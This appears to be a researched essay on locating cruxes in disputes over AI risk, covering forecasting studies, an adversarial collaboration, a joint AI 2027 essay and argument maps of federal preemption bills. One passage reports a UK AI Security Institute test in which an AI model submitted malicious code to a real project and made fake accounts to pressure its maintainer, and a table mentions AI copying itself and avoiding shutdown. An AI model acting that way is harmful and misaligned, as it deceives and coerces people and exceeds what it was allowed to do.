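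Eight superforecasters spent about a minute judging each of these questions, and the researchers drew up a shortlist. The forecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each shortlisted question, and also rated ten of the most popular AI questions from the websites Metaculus and Manifold. Among the questions with answers due by 2030, the interview questions averaged nine times the VOI of the popular ones, measured as a share of the maximum (*p* = .025), and a popular question about language models playing chess scored 0.00%.

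The most informative question in the study scored 6.34% of the maximum. It was whether, by 2050, AI would kill more than a million people without anyone intending it, and whether experts would then judge that the world's response had not noticeably reduced the risk of a repeat. Its answer would remove only about a sixteenth of a typical forecaster's uncertainty, and might not be known until 2050.

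Among questions with an answer due by 2030, the highest-scoring was whether AI systems would shut large numbers of people out of their bank accounts, elections, travel, the internet, housing or jobs. It scored 3.55% of the maximum, mostly because of one forecaster, who gave the event only a 0.5% chance but would have raised their probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. The question scored 25% for that forecaster and an average of about half a percent for the other seven.

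That forecaster's answer also shows that an unlikely event can be more than a red flag. A 0.5% chance that the forecaster's risk estimate rises to 10% contributes 0.05 percentage points, which is half of the forecaster's entire 0.1% risk of extinction. By contrast, Ruth's military takeover accounts for less than a two-hundredth of her 20%. The less likely a person thinks the disaster is, the rarer an event can be and still matter.

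With only eight forecasters, one unusual opinion can decide a ranking, and the ninefold difference might not appear in a larger study. All eight put the risk of extinction below 1%. The comparison also favored the interview questions, because the researchers shortlisted most of them for doing well in an earlier round but chose the popular questions by how many people had used them. However, results in that round only weakly predicted the final scores, so the advantage may have been small.

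The same question can carry very different weight for different people. The question of whether the world would still lack an AI that was both highly capable and demonstrably aligned by 2070 scored 0.37% among the superforecasters and 14.71% among the six concerned experts who rated it. An analyst who used only the superforecasters' ratings would have dropped the question that mattered most to the experts.

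### What a single probability hides

VOI and VOD both start from single probabilities, and two people can give the same probability for very different reasons. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), uses a six-sided die to explain the problem. You have seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. From these, you might estimate a one in three chance of rolling a star, but the die could have anywhere from one to four stars.

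Lohn proposes splitting an opinion into three parts that add up to one: certainty that the event will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. For the die these are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. The first part is called Belief. Plausibility is Belief plus ignorance, or 4/6. The ordinary probability is Belief divided by the sum of the two certainties, which is again one in three.

A 25% chance of catastrophe could then stand for 0.25, 0.75 and 0, the opinion of someone who considers catastrophe unlikely and thinks they know all they need to. It could also stand for 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996, the opinion of someone who knows almost nothing. Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and that it won't.

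The two extra questions could change where an analyst looks for a crux. Suppose one group puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% and another at 25%. Lohn shows that both could have the same Belief, 0.0005, if the first group had strong evidence against catastrophe and the second had hardly any evidence either way. They would then agree about the case for catastrophe, so an analyst would waste time by continuing to probe it.

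VOI already captures some of this difference. Someone whose 25% is based on almost no evidence should change their estimate a lot when they see new evidence, so their *p*₁ and *p*₀ should be far apart. But VOI captures this only if an analyst happens to ask about the right evidence.

Lohn acknowledges that this remedy has problems too. Different rules for combining experts' opinions can give different and sometimes paradoxical results. Experts have also had far less practice judging Belief than probability, and Lohn knew of no one who had tried the approach on AI risk.

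### Why the measures don't work for values

VOI and VOD can only be calculated for a question that will eventually have an answer. Ruth can give a probability that an AI accident will kill 1,000 people by 2030, but she can't give one for how much lost innovation a safer AI industry is worth, because no event will settle that question.

The measures can also miss a disagreement over values. Two people who accept the one-in-ten risk in Bostrom's calculation have no gap between their forecasts, but they can still give opposite advice because their values differ.

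A wide gap in beliefs can also make no difference to policy. One of the sceptics in Rosenberg and colleagues' project thought that a 1% chance of most of humanity dying called for the same policy response as a 25% chance, since both were far too high. A question that closed that gap wouldn't change what this person recommends. An analyst who finds a question with a high VOD therefore still has to ask both sides which policy they would support if the answer were yes, and which if it were no.

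## What happened when people who disagree about AI risk searched for cruxes together?

Rosenberg and colleagues applied VOI and VOD in a 2023 project in which 22 people with opposing views of AI's dangers spent eight weeks looking for cruxes together. Researchers call this kind of joint work between opponents an adversarial collaboration. In 2025, some of the people who wrote *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* held a less structured two-day workshop that led to a joint essay. Neither attempt changed many minds, but both give an outsider a better idea of where the two sides disagree than their public arguments do.

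### Eight weeks of argument

The 2023 project followed an earlier attempt, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Experts and superforecasters made predictions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, and earned rewards for persuasive arguments. On AI, neither group persuaded the other much. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, compared with 0.38% for the median superforecaster. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments before, and that a couple of months of discussion alongside a dozen other questions was too little time to absorb them.

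So the institute recruited fewer people and gave them one subject. Eleven were sceptics from the tournament who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1%, and nine of these were superforecasters. The other eleven were "concerned" participants, mostly AI safety researchers. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, had recommended many of them. The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse that kept the world's population below a million or its economy below $1 trillion a year for a million years.

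The sceptics read a series of essays on why AI might matter so much, and most of them attended question sessions with experts from organisations such as DeepMind. Everyone argued on a private forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a call with someone from the other camp. The two summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes. Participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas. The researchers turned the best into 33 questions that took about ten minutes each to answer, and four that took about an hour. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

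By the end, the median sceptic's estimate had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned estimate had fallen from 25% to 20%. The arguments explained little of even this small change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them cited how politicians and the public had reacted to GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March. One of these three went from 60% to 30%. Only one of the six mentioned a consideration about the risk itself, how often other species had died out after humans appeared.

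Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain much of the gap that remained. In a final survey, participants listed the three best arguments for each side, and the two camps' lists were similar. Rosenberg and colleagues call this "moderate evidence" against misunderstanding in their summary and "strong evidence" in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems right, because a reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary noticed that the sceptics' list of arguments for concern left out the concerned group's first argument, that many things must go right for humanity to survive.

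### What would have changed their minds

The two camps expected different things to happen by 2030, as the medians below show, but this accounted for little of their disagreement. For comparison, their median risk estimates at the start were 25% and 0.1%.

| Event by 2030 | Chance, concerned | Chance, sceptics | Risk if it happens, concerned | Risk if it happens, sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
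| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |
| Two major powers are at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.2% |
| Top superforecasters expect a technology that could kill everyone by 2100 | 40% | 20% | 25% | 0.75% |
| AI solves one of a list of famous problems in mathematics | 10% | 20% | 20% | 0.12% |

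The question about evaluators, such as the testing organisation METR, was the best convergent crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. In one typical pair, whom the researchers call Blake and Yael, Blake started at 0.2% and Yael at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. Yael's estimate would rise to 30.5% if evaluators found the three abilities and fall to 19.4% if they found nothing by the deadline. Blake's would barely move either way. Using the pair's combined probability of 22% that evaluators would find the abilities, the expected gap is about 21.7 points. This is one point narrower than before, or about 5% of their disagreement as measured by VOD.

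If the answer is yes, Blake and Yael would end up further apart. Their disagreement is expected to narrow only if the answer is no, because Yael would then have seen years of progress without this danger appearing.

In principle, a large gap can depend on one question. Rosenberg and colleagues imagine two people at 1% and 40% who both think that explosive economic growth by 2030 would make extinction very likely, and whose disagreement is almost entirely about whether that growth will happen. A few real pairs were a little like this. For a sceptic called Flint and a concerned participant called Riley, the evaluators' findings would remove 23% of the disagreement. But for most pairs no question came close, and nobody asked participants how they would react to several surprises at once, so the questions' separate effects can't simply be added up.

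The most useful question for each camp was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned participants would be far less worried if leading alignment researchers became less worried, while the median sceptic wouldn't react at all. Learning whether those researchers had become less worried would therefore be expected to widen the gap between a typical pair by about 10%. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants took a change of mind among people they trusted as a sign of new evidence, and doubt that they were merely deferring. The next most useful questions for the concerned group were about war and progress on alignment, and for the sceptics they were about lethal technologies and AI that had visibly sought power.

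Some popular topics did not work as cruxes. The median member of each camp would not have changed their estimate of the risk on learning whether the American economy grew by 4% a year, or whether the government required companies to test AI systems before deploying them. They may still have thought testing was useful, since a new law can also be a sign of growing danger.

Quick answers were also unreliable. After spending ten minutes on the possibility of two escalating AI disasters by 2030, the concerned participants gave a median risk of 37% if those disasters happened, which was higher than their original estimate. After an hour on nearly the same question, their median was 17%, which was lower than the original. Individual answers to the longer version ranged from 6% to 90%.

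### The same worry, centuries apart

The two camps were much closer on the distant future. Both thought AI would very likely outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant areas of thinking by 2100. The median probability was 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450.

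At one participant's suggestion, the researchers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI: extinction, the loss of half the human population, or a world in which people on average rate their lives below 4 out of 10.

| When the first such outcome happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

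(These are medians, so the columns don't add up to exactly 100%.)

Over a thousand years, the camps put the chance of disaster at 40% and 30%. These estimates are close because they cover both a longer list of outcomes and a longer period. With the longer list alone, the concerned camp's estimate for the period before 2100 is less than five times the sceptics', whereas for existential catastrophe it was more than 150 times as high.

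The sceptics gave several reasons for expecting a long delay. A few important tasks might still need people, as happened with self-driving cars. Robots might lag behind software. Societies might also develop powerful AI without deploying it widely, which the median sceptic thought 20% likely and the median concerned participant 4%.

Someone who expects trouble after 2100 has less reason to accept costly emergency measures now, but may well want institutions that can deal with it later. Still, I would not rely much on these figures if I were advising a government. Many participants stressed how little they trusted their own long-range forecasts, and most research on forecasting skill covers periods of two years or less. Both camps may have chosen numbers nearer the middle of the scale because they had so little evidence.

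### One failure or all of them

Rosenberg and colleagues attribute much of the remaining disagreement to differences in worldview. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The concerned participants started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived.

One unconvinced reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that nobody knew whether the concerned group trusted long theoretical arguments in general or only this one, which might be special pleading. Another thought such arguments were unavoidable for anyone who predicts a break with the past, since a sceptic can simply say that nothing of the kind has ever happened. The study can't settle this, because the two groups also differed in profession. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, and most of the concerned group worked on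 AI safety.

Teshi, a concerned participant, offered a more specific explanation. Teshi wrote that sceptics tend to list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply their probabilities, which gives a small chance of extinction. Concerned people instead multiply the probabilities of the things that must go right for humanity to survive, and get a small chance of survival.

The choice between these two methods can matter more than any of the probabilities. Suppose two people agree that each of four safeguards independently has a 70% chance of holding. One thinks a catastrophe requires all four to fail, and so puts the risk at 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%. The other thinks one failure is enough, and so puts it at 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%, which is nearly a hundred times higher.

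This is also the argument the sceptics left out of their summary. It seems a better candidate for a crux than "worldview" because people can examine it. They can list the safeguards and ask, for each one, whether the others would make up for its failure.

### What events have answered so far

Most of the project's questions stay open until 2030, but at least one already has an answer. That question was whether AI would solve the Collatz conjecture, one of Hilbert's remaining problems or one of the Millennium Prize problems. In November 2026, a proof produced with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, which is both a Hilbert problem and a Millennium Prize problem. Both camps had thought such a result unlikely, with the sceptics giving it a 20% chance and the concerned 10%. By their own account, it should hardly affect their views on risk.

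The answers to two other questions can depend heavily on the wording. One was whether a developer would try to disable or destroy an expensive AI system after it sought power, for example by hacking or by manipulating people. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, October 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. That looks like one of the listed behaviours, but the answer is yes only if the developer also tried to disable or destroy the model because of it.

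The other was the question about two escalating disasters. The first disaster could qualify by doing $1 billion of damage within three days. In October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, as The Record (November 2026) reported in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*. They hijacked one of the exchange's AI tools during the attack, but a security executive told The Jerusalem Post (November 2026), in *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, that the other steps in the attack needed no AI. Under the project's rules, AI caused a disaster only if more than 80% of a panel believes it wouldn't have happened without AI developed after 2022, and panelists could easily disagree about whether this theft meets that condition.

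By 2025, 38 of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares those answers with the predictions. Both the experts and the superforecasters had badly underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which the experts had given an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across that result and three benchmarks, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%.

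The short-term forecasts don't show that the worried experts understand AI better or that their estimates of extinction risk deserve more trust. Over all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that assumes nothing will change. The experts were too optimistic about green technology, more so than the superforecasters. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and it cost $7.50. Accuracy on the short-term questions was unrelated to how worried people were about long-term risks.

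### Two days without a disagreement

The later attempt began in July 2025 at a workshop that CSET hosted. Thomas Larsen of the *AI 2027* team, Sayash Kapoor and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini attended. They recall in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* that they spent two days looking for a strong disagreement about the near future and were surprised not to find one. Carlini drafted the essay from conversations there and elsewhere, and both sides rewrote it until they felt it represented their views.

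The essay lists eleven agreements. Besides the rules on disclosure, auditing and whistleblowers, the authors agree that AI shouldn't control critical systems such as nuclear weapons, that governments need their own technical experts, and that rapid improvement of AI in secret would be dangerous. They also think it is generally good for AI to spread through the economy. Their shared forecasts are more surprising:

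- AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI", which can do virtually everything top humans can. If strong AGI arrives within a decade, the result won't be normal at all.
- AI may match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028.
- Even at the end of 2029, AI may be unable to book a flight reliably on an ordinary website.
- Strong AGI probably won't arrive before 2029. Early that year, people will still do most jobs, and AIs won't be able to discover new science independently.
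- AI will matter at least as much as the internet.

The two sides still disagree about what limits AI progress. *AI 2027* argues that the main limit is how much of AI research still needs people, and predicts that progress will accelerate dramatically once AI can do all of it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the main limits are outside the laboratory. They argue that nobody can build strong AGI just by scaling up language models, because it would have to learn from use in the real world, which takes time.

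This is close to a crux, and Narayanan and Kapoor nearly say so. They accept that their view will have failed if strong AGI is developed and deployed within the next decade, and they say they are more likely to be wrong if AI starts to improve itself.

The workshop's result resembles that of the 2023 project, except in what the two sides expected in the near term. Blake and Yael's camps expected different things by 2030, though they would mostly still have disagreed about 2100 once they knew what had happened. The two sides in the essay expected much the same things in the next few years, so near-term events could hardly test their disagreement.

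### The forecast that opponents shared

The forecast about science has already failed in mathematics, more than two years early. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem about how well computers can approximate the answers to hard questions. Scott Aaronson (October 2026) reported in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, considered the construction completely new. The next month, three computer scientists solved another problem that had been open for decades by publishing a fast method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network. Aaronson (November 2026) noted in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that they wrote that AI had generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention".

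One could defend the forecast by saying that mathematics isn't science, or that AI isn't independent while people choose the problems and check the answers. It helps to describe what AI can do without using the words "science" and "independent". AI can supply the decisive new idea for an important open problem with hardly any human help. These proofs don't show that it can choose its own research programme and run experiments to learn how nature works. But a reader in November 2025 would probably have taken the forecast to rule out both.

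The other forecasts are holding up better. Many benchmarks that were hard in 2025 are now largely solved, as the authors expected. One of those they named, a programming test called SWE-bench, also supports Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about what benchmarks measure. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), OpenAI decided that the best-known version of SWE-bench had lost its value, because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests OpenAI checked rejected correct solutions.

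The advances in mathematics bear less clearly on the authors' remaining dispute, because Narayanan and Kapoor's outside limits matter least in that field. A computer can check a proof without waiting for results from the outside world. Those limits matter more in AI research than in mathematics, but less than in some other fields. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) estimated that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of the tasks in monitoring training runs but only 25% of those in writing code that serves models. Both sides had predicted that automating one part of research would leave another part as the bottleneck, so these figures don't yet favour either side.

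A claim that opponents agree on doesn't depend on whatever they disagree about, but it can still depend on a mistake they share. In the tournament, experts and superforecasters often agreed about short-term developments in AI, and both underestimated them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an earlier case, in which the researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of AI benchmarks from 2021 to 2023. AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on tests such as MATH, a set of competition math problems. Before relying on a forecast because both camps accept it, it is worth checking how accurate such shared forecasts have been, and on AI they have tended to be too low.

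### What a project delivers when nobody converges

Scientists who collaborate with their opponents rarely switch sides either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 such projects, mostly in psychology and economics. About 34% said that they or their adversary had changed their beliefs, 24% said that neither had, and 41% said it was complicated. None said the results had favoured their opponent's theory over their own, and five complained that their adversary hadn't changed position enough. One scholar said that people don't change their minds much but do become a little more open-minded.

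These figures may well make the method look better than it is, because everyone who answered had finished or nearly finished a project, and the survey relied on their own accounts. Tetlock, who also worked on the 2023 project, is a leading advocate of the method. Still, 27 of the 29 were willing to do it again, nine of them only under particular circumstances, and most thought the research was better than their usual work. Having to justify each choice to an opponent exposed assumptions they would otherwise have missed. One team found that its own analysis method had caused part of the contradiction it was trying to explain.

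Unlike those scholars, the participants in the 2023 project couldn't run an experiment and look at the result, because the evidence they needed was years away. They mostly exchanged arguments, and many already knew the main ones, so it isn't surprising that their estimates barely moved. A better measure of the project is whether it taught outsiders more about the dispute, and by that measure it did fairly well. It made two common explanations less likely: that the camps hadn't listened to each other, and that they merely expected different things by 2030. It also revealed the disagreement about timing, which the headline figures of 20% and 0.12% don't show.

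The project also left a record that others can use in 2030 to check who predicted events better and whether people revise their estimates as they said they would. There is already some reason to doubt that they will. The concerned participants often said that new AI policies wouldn't affect their estimates much, yet several lowered their estimates within weeks because politicians had begun to pay attention. An analyst should treat "this would change my mind" as a person's forecast about themselves, which can be wrong.

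The Asterisk essay is more immediately useful to a legislator because it identifies the measures both sides support. Its authors recommend them as sensible in any possible future, so their failed forecast about science doesn't count against disclosure rules or whistleblower protections. If anything, knowing what the companies are building is more urgent when AI advances faster than both sides expected.

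## How does an argument map show which premises two sides do not share?

The 2023 project took up eight weeks of 22 people's time. An analyst who has only the two sides' published statements can instead draw an argument map without anyone's cooperation. The map is a diagram that shows which claims support or attack others. The analyst breaks the arguments into separate claims and checks whether both sides accept each one.

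### The parts of a map

Ruth's conclusion, that AI developers should need a licence, goes at the top of the map, and her reasons go underneath. One reason is that official tests would catch dangers the companies miss. This depends on two premises, that outside testers with full access can find such dangers and that a government can afford to hire people who are good enough. The map joins these premises because the reason needs both, so Karim defeats it if he refutes either one. Ruth might add that records of the tests would help injured people prove their case in court. This reason is independent of the first, and would still count for something if government testers never found anything new.

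Karim can raise an objection to the conclusion, such as that testing would delay useful models. A rebuttal is a reason against that objection, such as the ninety-day limit on tests.

The American legal scholar John Henry Wigmore drew an early version of such diagrams in 1913, to trace how each item of evidence in a trial bore on what the lawyers had to prove. In 1958 the British philosopher Stephen Toulmin separated the data behind a claim from the warrant, the general rule that lets someone infer the claim from the data. Speakers often leave the warrant unsaid. Around 1970 Werner Kunz and Horst Rittel designed issue-based information systems for planning problems. These systems start from a question and list the rival answers, each with the arguments for and against it, so they suit disputes with more than two options.

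### Mapping the fight over state AI laws

To map a public dispute, an analyst can follow six steps:

1. Write the conclusion as a precise proposal.
2. Split each side's reasons into single claims.
3. Add the implicit premises, which the arguments need but their authors don't state.
4. Merge duplicates, where people have made the same claim in different words.
5. Mark which side accepts each claim.
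6. Read off the claims that one side accepts and the other rejects.

"Congress should bar states from regulating frontier AI" is too vague for the first step, because Congress has considered several quite different bars. One is in the Great American AI Act, a draft that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published in June 2026. It would require companies that build the most advanced models to publish how they handle catastrophic risks, report serious incidents and submit to outside audits. In exchange, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported, it would override state laws for three years. The bar would cover any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, which is precise enough to map.

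*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) is the best statement of the case against the draft, and it also contains much of the case for it. Bullock calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI that anyone has proposed, but thinks it would do more harm than good as written. In the map below, "supporters" are people who want one national rulebook, including the draft's sponsors and technology trade groups, and "critics" are Bullock and others who opposed the draft.

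**Conclusion: for three years, Congress should bar states from specifically regulating the development of AI models, and should regulate the most advanced developers itself.**

- **Reason 1: Washington has to learn how to regulate AI.**
  - 1a. Within ten years, AI may threaten national security badly enough to need serious regulation. *(both)*
  - 1b. Only the federal government could carry that out. *(both)*
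  - 1c. It can't build the expertise in a few months, so it should start now. *(both)*
  - 1d. Implicit: Congress won't pass federal rules without a bar on state laws as broad as this one. *(supporters only)*
- **Reason 2: one rulebook is cheaper than fifty.**
  - 2a. If Congress lets them, states will keep passing new laws on AI development. *(both)*
  - 2b. Differences between those laws would slow AI companies down considerably. *(supporters; Bullock doesn't discuss it)*
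  - 2c. Implicit: the delay would do more harm than the state laws would do good. *(supporters only)*
- **Objection 3: the bar is too broad.**
  - 3a. Courts would apply it to laws on other subjects, such as child safety. *(critics only)*
    - Rebuttal: it reaches only the three existing state laws on frontier safety, and later ones like them.
  - 3b. Implicit: the federal rules wouldn't do the work of those other laws. *(critics; supporters unclear)*
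- **Objection 4: the federal rules would go out of date.**
  - 4a. Stronger AI will bring dangers that rules written in 2026 don't cover. *(critics and at least one supporter)*
  - 4b. States would legislate against those dangers. *(follows from 2a)*
  - 4c. The federal government wouldn't respond in time. *(critics; supporters unclear)*
    - Rebuttal: the Commerce Department could tighten the rules without a new law.

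Claims 1a to 1c come from Bullock's own essay and make a good case for federal rules, but they don't support barring state rules, since the two could coexist. A supporter of the bar also needs something like 1d. The draft provides some evidence for 1d because it was a trade. Trahan accepted a broad bar, and Obernolte, who had wanted to override state laws and put almost nothing in their place, accepted real duties for developers. Bullock argues that the broad bar makes the bill harder to pass, because state laws such as those on child safety have powerful supporters.

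Both sides accept premise 2a, though supporters mention it as a threat and critics as a hope. Bullock thinks it is safe to predict that states will pass laws that would have been politically unrealistic in 2026. An analyst who paid attention only to each side's tone might think they disagree about this forecast.

Merging duplicates makes the map much shorter. One of Trahan's allies in the House wanted to avoid a "fifty-state patchwork", and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, warned Connecticut's governor of a "fragmented regulatory environment". These are the same reason. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project told the Washington Examiner, in *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", which is the same as objection 4.

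Some prominent arguments don't belong on this map because they address a different conclusion. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, has argued for a year that neither the president nor the Federal Trade Commission has the authority to override state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) traces that argument through an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement. EPIC may well be right about all three, but the map's conclusion is about an act of Congress.

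CCIA's best-known figure is its chief economist's estimate that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that this estimate rests on the association's own assumptions. It also covers state AI laws in general and was published seven months before the draft. The draft would leave many of those laws in place, so the figure can't support 2b without a separate estimate for laws on development.

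### When the sponsors rewrote the bill

Claim 3a looked like the best candidate for a crux. The phrase "specifically regulating" had never appeared in a federal law that overrides state ones, so nobody could be sure what it covered. Bullock thought courts would consider a state law's effects as well as its wording. The Supreme Court had earlier struck down a Californian ban on selling certain pork because the ban in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operated, which federal law did not allow states to do. By the same logic, a chatbot law that a company could obey only by retraining its model might count as regulating development. Bullock predicted that if the sponsors could show clearly that the bar covered only state laws that the federal rules would replace, most of the AI safety community and several other groups of critics would support the bill or become neutral.

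The sponsors soon made roughly that change. Section 9 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which they introduced in July, would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in only three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. It explicitly lets states keep making laws to protect minors and most laws on how people use AI. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as Section 9's targets.

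At least one critic, the consumer group Public Knowledge, changed sides. It had opposed the June draft because it considered the bar too broad, but it endorsed the July bill, according to a release on Capitol Releases, a site that collects politicians' statements. In the release, the bill's sponsors attribute the change to the narrower bar. They had also strengthened the rules on audits and reporting, so the narrower bar may not be the only reason, but the endorsement is consistent with Bullock's prediction.

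Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected that the new bill would still override state safeguards and give whistleblowers no way to report violations. The first complaint fits the map, because narrowing the bar answers objection 3 but not objection 4. States would still be unable to strengthen their rules on catastrophic risk as AI improved. Even Representative Suhas Subramanyam, who supports the bill, called it "only the first step" in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*.

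In November, Trahan proposed a second change, which would turn the bar into a floor by overriding only state laws that were less protective than the federal one. This deals with objection 4 but weakens reason 2, since developers would again face whatever stricter rules each state added. It also needs a new premise, that somebody can tell which of two laws is more protective. If a state required audits twice as often as the federal law did but let companies keep the results secret, a court might struggle to decide which law was more protective.

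The two rewrites have narrowed the June disagreement to whether the freedom of states to go further than Congress is worth the burden of differing rules. That is partly a question of values, but the size of the burden is a causal question, and there is little evidence that it is large. Bullock describes the transparency rules in the California, New York and Illinois laws as substantially identical. They could diverge later, and Illinois has already added audits.

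None of this is law yet. By 29 November, Trahan had published a summary of the floor but not its full text. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that a Senate draft would instead override state laws, while giving AI companies a duty of care and letting the government block unsafe models. Democrats will hold both chambers of Congress from January, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026), so 1d may also need a fresh look, since it is a forecast about what Congress will accept.

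### Does mapping make people reason better?

The evidence comes almost entirely from students. Cullen, Fan and colleagues (2018), in *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding*, studied a 12-week undergraduate seminar in which students met weekly to map passages from philosophy papers and got individual feedback on mapping exercises. The students and a control group answered logical reasoning questions from the American law school admission test before and after the seminar.

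The seminar students improved by 0.71 standard deviations more than the control group (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 1.04). If the gains followed a bell curve, the typical seminar student improved more than about three quarters of the control group did. Graders who didn't know which group had written each essay also preferred the seminar students' final essays, by 0.87 standard deviations, though the confidence interval was wide (0.26 to 1.48).

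These are large effects for a university course. But the researchers didn't assign students to the seminar at random, and it offered a lot besides diagrams. A small class with a teacher who corrects everyone's work each week might help students whatever it studied. Much of the research on diagramming has a similar problem. Barstow, Fazio and colleagues (2016), in *The Impacts of Domain-General vs. Domain-Specific Diagramming Tools on Writing*, noted that most studies compare diagramming with no diagramming, which can't show whether diagrams are better than spending the same hours on a careful written outline.

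Argument mapping could plausibly bring some benefit in politics too. Cullen and Sharma, in *Short Report on Initial Polarization/Argument Visualization Study*, suggest that political prose may polarise people because readers are bad at extracting the argument from it and fall back on biased rules of thumb. But a student who maps a philosophy paper works from one author's reasoning, usually set out with some care, while an analyst of the fight over state laws works from press releases and has to guess at premises like 1d, so students' improved test scores don't show that the analyst's guesses will be right.

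### Maps of the arguments about AI risk

*Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* (Cottier and Shah, 2019), the best-known map of an AI dispute, covers technical questions rather than policy. It diagrams the hypotheses that seemed to divide researchers, with arrows showing which dangers and research plans each answer supports. One hypothesis is that the first artificial general intelligence will act like a single agent pursuing a goal, rather than a collection of specialised services. Researchers who believe this have more reason to want something close to a mathematical proof that a system is safe, while those who don't can put more trust in correcting mistakes as they go. The diagram made it easier to see that a disagreement over research methods might depend on a forecast about what kind of machine people will build.

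Cottier and Shah left out premises that they considered uncontroversial among AI safety researchers, for example that an AI could combine high intelligence with almost any goal. This keeps the diagram readable for those researchers but makes it less useful for understanding outside sceptics, who may reject those premises. A reader within the field also commented that the diagram had no box for whether AI developers will be careful by default, a question that divides Shah from many people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. One of the pair agreed that this was a crux.

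Cottier later worked with others on a larger version, the Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR). Its 2022 report describes a software model that can include probabilities, so a user could change one estimate and see what else changes. Other signs of use are modest. One reader of the 2019 diagram had started using it to analyse technology companies and was trying to number its boxes so people could cite them.

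On the debating website Kialo, anyone can build trees of claims for and against a thesis and vote on how much each claim affects the one above it. But each claim is a separate pro or con, so users can't link premises like 1a to 1d, and a missing premise is easy to overlook. The votes also come from whoever visits the site, so they don't show which claims a trade association or a senator accepts.

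### Where maps mislead

A plain map doesn't show how confident people are in each premise, so it can hide a disagreement completely. Reason 1 holds only if all four of its premises are true. Suppose the premises are independent, and one person is 95% sure of each while another is 60% sure. Both would mark all four as "accept", but the first would think the whole reason has an 81% chance of holding (0.95⁴), and the second 13% (0.6⁴). Asking for probabilities fixes this but takes a good deal more work.

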